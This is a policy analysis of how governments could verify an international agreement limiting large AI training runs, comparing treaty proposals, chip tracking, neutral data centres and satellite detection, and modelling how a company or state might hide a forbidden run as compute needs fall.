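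Their main proposal would let an operator prove what its chips did without revealing its models or data. As the chips work, they or the network equipment produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the code and data in use. The string doesn't reveal the data, but it wouldn't match if the operator later substituted different code or data. The operator sends the real data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. Computers there compare the data with the string, run the verifier's tests and release only the results.

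Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce these strings. Without them, the system would need new devices in the network. These might take as little as several months to design, build and install, though Harack and colleagues say many questions about cost and scale remain open. They conclude that countries couldn't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

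In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further and draft a treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous access. Intelligence agencies and police would search for chips kept elsewhere. The treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

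The treaty's limits on chips don't fully enforce its limits on FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22. An owner of 16 unregistered chips could therefore carry out a run that needs approval without getting it, and the coalition might learn of it only from an informant.

| Design | Whom countries must trust | What it leaves uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
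| Baker and colleagues | Chip makers, or whoever examines the taps and sensors | Projects with fewer than thousands of chips |
| Harack and colleagues | The builders and guards of the neutral data centre | Most AI in weapons and other mobile devices |
| Scher and colleagues | The US and Chinese governments and their intelligence agencies | Groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents |

A newer proposal, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes Plan A, a deal between the United States and China. The plan's central idea is to make all AI research public, so that each country can see what the others are doing and object to it.

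### More measures for declared sites than for hidden ones

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into categories. Fifteen categories concern declared sites, eleven concern new chips, and eight concern hidden sites. They concluded that the proposals focus more on declared sites than on hidden ones.

The category counts depend partly on how finely the measures were divided. On average, a category appears in just under four proposals, both for declared sites and for hidden ones. The gap is clearer in individual proposals. Two of the eight include no measure for finding hidden sites, although both would ban training above a fixed size. Only two include financial intelligence. The eight proposals aren't independent, since Aaron Scher helped write three of them.

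Declared sites may deserve the extra attention if researchers can make faster progress there, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider possible. But Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an evader can get round almost any limit by using unmonitored compute. Lifland wants AI companies to report regularly what they use their compute for, and outside auditors to check the reports.

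Dean and Larsen (2026) work out such a scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They find their basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, but estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to show that a company has moved most of its compute away from research. But for a company with a million H100-equivalents, a 6% error would be 60,000 H100-equivalents, which it could use to complete a very large forbidden run.

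### What exists today

| Part of the system | State in December 2026 | Missing for a training limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End-use checks and export licences | In use | Authority over what chips compute |
| Satellite images and electricity records | In use for other purposes | Reliability against deliberate hiding |
| Security features for confidential computing | Present in some leading chips | Resistance to attack by a state |
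| Reply timing | Demonstrated on H100s | Widespread use |
| Detectors that recognise training | Tested on up to eight chips and in simulations | Trials at a full data centre |
| Network taps and a neutral data centre | Designs | Working versions |
| Worldwide chip registry and inspectorate | Designs | An agreement to create them |

In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let operators switch the data centres back on for permitted work. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States build a fully verifiable data centre and set up research programmes on verification.

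Some companies have voluntarily started to disclose more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company.

### One hidden training run, layer by layer

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a private company secretly plans one of 10^27 FLOP over two years. The company needs about 20,000 H100s if it trains with 8-bit numbers, or twice as many with 16-bit numbers. With cooling, 20,000 chips draw about 32 MW. The company buys them through front companies and installs them in one undeclared building. The verifier has every tool described so far.

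The company first spends $750 million on 2,500 eight-chip servers, at $300,000 each. A bank might flag some of the payments, but ten front companies that each spent $75 million could pass for ordinary server dealers. Nothing looks wrong in the registry either, because every chip has a recorded buyer.

The first strong signal probably comes when the company moves the chips and disconnects them from the location checks. If a million chips are subject to these checks and 1% are offline for innocent reasons, another 20,000 would triple the number offline, and those 20,000 would all trace back to the same few buyers. The verifier could notice this within weeks, whereas an annual audit might take a year.

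The building is also large enough to attract attention before training starts. It would draw 32 MW, about three times the 10 MW below which satellites begin to miss sites, and someone would have to ask the utility for the connection. Once the chips were running, the utility would see a steady load and charge about $22 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The company could hide better by using an old factory that already has cooling towers and a large substation, or by generating its own power.

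Chip telemetry detects nothing, because the verifier has no equipment at the site. Random inspections are also a poor way to find a single building. With 100 candidate sites, inspectors would have to visit 95 of them for a 95% chance of reaching the right one. However, a builder, technician or engineer could report the site at any time.

A private company would therefore struggle to hide this run for two years if someone compared the signals and acted on them. The Super Micro case, in which the buyer acquired about four times as many chips, shows that this may not happen.

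If the company had bought its chips before the registry existed, the verifier would lose the early signals from purchases and location checks. It would then depend mainly on satellites, electricity records and insiders.

### If a government is the evader

| Layer | When it might first give a signal | Private company | Government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registry and location checks | When the chips move | Strong for new chips | Useful only for imported chips |
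| Supply-chain intelligence | At purchase or delivery | Useful | Foreign suppliers' records only |
| Bank reports and audits | Weeks to a year after payment | Weak to moderate | None if the state controls them |
| Satellite images | During construction | Strong for a new building | The same, unless the site is underground |
| Electricity records | At or before the start of training | Strong if the site uses the grid | None if the state falsifies them |
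| Chip telemetry | Never, at an undeclared site | None | None |
| Inspections | After a lead | Usually decisive | The state can refuse or delay |
| Insiders | At any time | Fairly likely | Mostly defectors |

If a government ran the same project, banks, auditors, customs records and electricity data would all become unreliable at once. The verifier would have only satellites, foreign intelligence, defectors and the records of any foreign suppliers.

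Old chip stocks would also be enough for a government, since this run needs only 2% of the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unaccounted for.

A government might not need to hide the building. It could put the chips in a known military data centre and refuse to let inspectors in, so the verifier couldn't tell what the chips were doing.

Governments and companies also face different consequences. A court can fine a company, and the authorities can cut off its electricity. Other countries can respond to a government's violations mainly with sanctions, export controls and the threat to resume their own AI development.

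### Cost and secrecy

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would be expensive for industry and financial markets and would block useful AI abilities as well as dangerous ones, but they consider a race to superintelligence worse. Their training limit is strict even by the standards of 2025. It would forbid anyone to repeat the training runs of two openly available models from that year, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took an estimated 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

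The number of inspectors needed depends on how small a site the rules cover. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, enough power for about 100 H100s. If every site needed five resident inspectors, the 0.1 MW threshold would require 50,000 to 150,000 people, compared with 1,700 to 6,600 for the 10 MW threshold. The real number would be lower because many data centres have no AI chips. The draft treaty would also reduce it by moving chips into fewer facilities, a measure that none of the other seven proposals includes.

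Companies also have reason to worry about their secrets. The evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could speed up other developers.

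METR was free to say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. That may satisfy readers who trust METR, but a rival government would want to check the redacted evidence. The neutral data centre is the best solution proposed so far, because it would test the real data without showing it to either side. Both countries would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the building, the computers or the tests.

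Plan A would remove most trade secrets. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that everyone could see anything an AI researcher could, such as training code or model designs. That would make research easier to check, but companies would lose much of their advantage over competitors. An evader would also get the latest methods without having to develop them.

Military work is even harder to monitor. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors don't see more than they need to. They also want researchers to study whether countries could verify data centres built in containers before moving them to secret locations. They expect only limited verification of AI in weapons, even after five years of work.

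### Concentrated power and countries outside the agreement

A system that can monitor the world's largest computers could give whoever controls it a great deal of power. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty creates some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think the risk is smaller than on the current path.

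*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that Plan A mainly regulates chips that cost around $40,000 each. Ordinary phones and laptops don't contain these chips, and hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute for them. But Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful gaming processors are nearly as capable as AI chips, so an agreement may have to cover these processors too or limit what they can do, which would bring the rules closer to affecting ordinary buyers.

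The essay's point about phones and laptops also leaves open who should control the largest data centres. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to large-scale computing and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This requirement makes abuse harder, but it lets one party block action against a real violation.

Countries outside the agreement could keep training AI models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, another country might catch up in a couple of years. They propose offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and putting pressure on other countries through export controls and sanctions. A country with no chip factories would find it hard to resist for long, though it could keep using the chips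 it already had.

The draft treaty's executive council would start with only the United States and China, because a small council can make decisions quickly. Many other governments would dislike having to admit inspectors under rules made by those two. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) supports layered controls but warns that separate national systems would leave gaps between countries. It also advises middle powers to be careful about relying on American AI infrastructure for their security, because US policy has been unpredictable. A wider council would probably be slower, but more countries might accept its decisions.

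### False confidence and ambiguous findings

An imperfect system might be worse than none if governments trusted it too much. Suppose one country thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating, and the system would detect cheating 60% of the time. If the system finds nothing, the country should lower its estimate to about 4%. If the system would detect cheating only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 8%. A government that treated a finding of no violations as proof of compliance in either case could fall behind without knowing it.

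Published estimates of detection rates would help governments avoid this mistake, and so would regular tests in which a friendly team tries to hide chips from the inspectors. Countries could also keep their own intelligence services looking for violations, as the draft treaty encourages.

A flag may also be hard to interpret. If satellites show a new 32 MW site and the government says it is a military communications centre, somebody has to decide whether that answer is good enough. Koopmanschap and Barten cover only detection and do not say what should trigger a response. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would see each other's computing but has no procedure for making decisions. Cotra says that governments that disliked a piece of research would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

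As a partial answer, Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so the verifier wouldn't have to prove what was inside the building. But any penalty would have to work without the accused government's consent. This would be especially hard under the draft treaty, because the United States and China would lead the council and are also the countries most able to cheat.

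### Falling compute needs

The most serious technical objection is that a dangerous model may soon need far fewer chips. Kaplan put most of the 2026 Claude models at no more than 10^26 FLOP, and backslashN cites a clarification that this includes the later stages of training. A two-year run of that size needs about 2,000 H100s and 3.2 MW, a tenth of what the hidden run above needs. Satellites do not work well on sites that small.

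The number is also likely to fall. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table shows what would happen if that rate continued and an evader wanted only the abilities that a 10^27 FLOP run would produce today.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100s for a two-year run | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
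| 0 | 10^27 | 20,000 | 32 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3,300 | 5.3 MW |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 560 | 0.9 MW |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 93 | 0.15 MW |

In less than five months, the site would shrink below 10,000 chips, roughly the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. After four years, the training run would need only about 15 chips, which is fewer than the draft treaty allows anyone to keep unregistered. Developers can also spread training over many small sites, which makes each one harder to find.

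An evader could use the trend to shorten the run instead. If the company with 20,000 chips waited eight months for better algorithms, it could finish the run in about seven months. It would have its model nine months earlier than if it had started at once, and the verifier would have seven months instead of 24 to notice the running site.

Nobody knows whether sixfold gains will last, and a small site may not get their full benefit. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, a new model design makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. An evader with a few hundred chips might therefore improve more slowly than the leading companies.

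The strongest models may also continue to need a lot of compute. In reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that matching it with the better methods of 2026 would take about 10^26 FLOP. That would take about ten weeks on 20,000 H100s.

One response is to lower the legal threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for regulating large developers, instead of 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the higher threshold had left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside the rules. A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous models, but inspectors then have to find smaller sites and inspect more of them.

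Another proposal is to limit what models can do instead of how much compute they use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan points out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The measure also works only for models the developer shows to the verifier, so it can't replace the search for hidden chips.

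The draft treaty would slow the trend itself by restricting research into better algorithms. That could allow more time, but research needs less equipment than training and is easier to hide, so the verifier would depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers. Plan A would publish the algorithms, which backslashN argues is safe only if someone monitors every cluster large enough to use them.

Falling compute needs weaken chip tracking less than they weaken the search for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a registry follows each chip individually, so it doesn't stop working at any particular cluster size. But an evader who needed only 560 chips could get them by diverting 70 servers or finding 560 old chips that nobody had registered.
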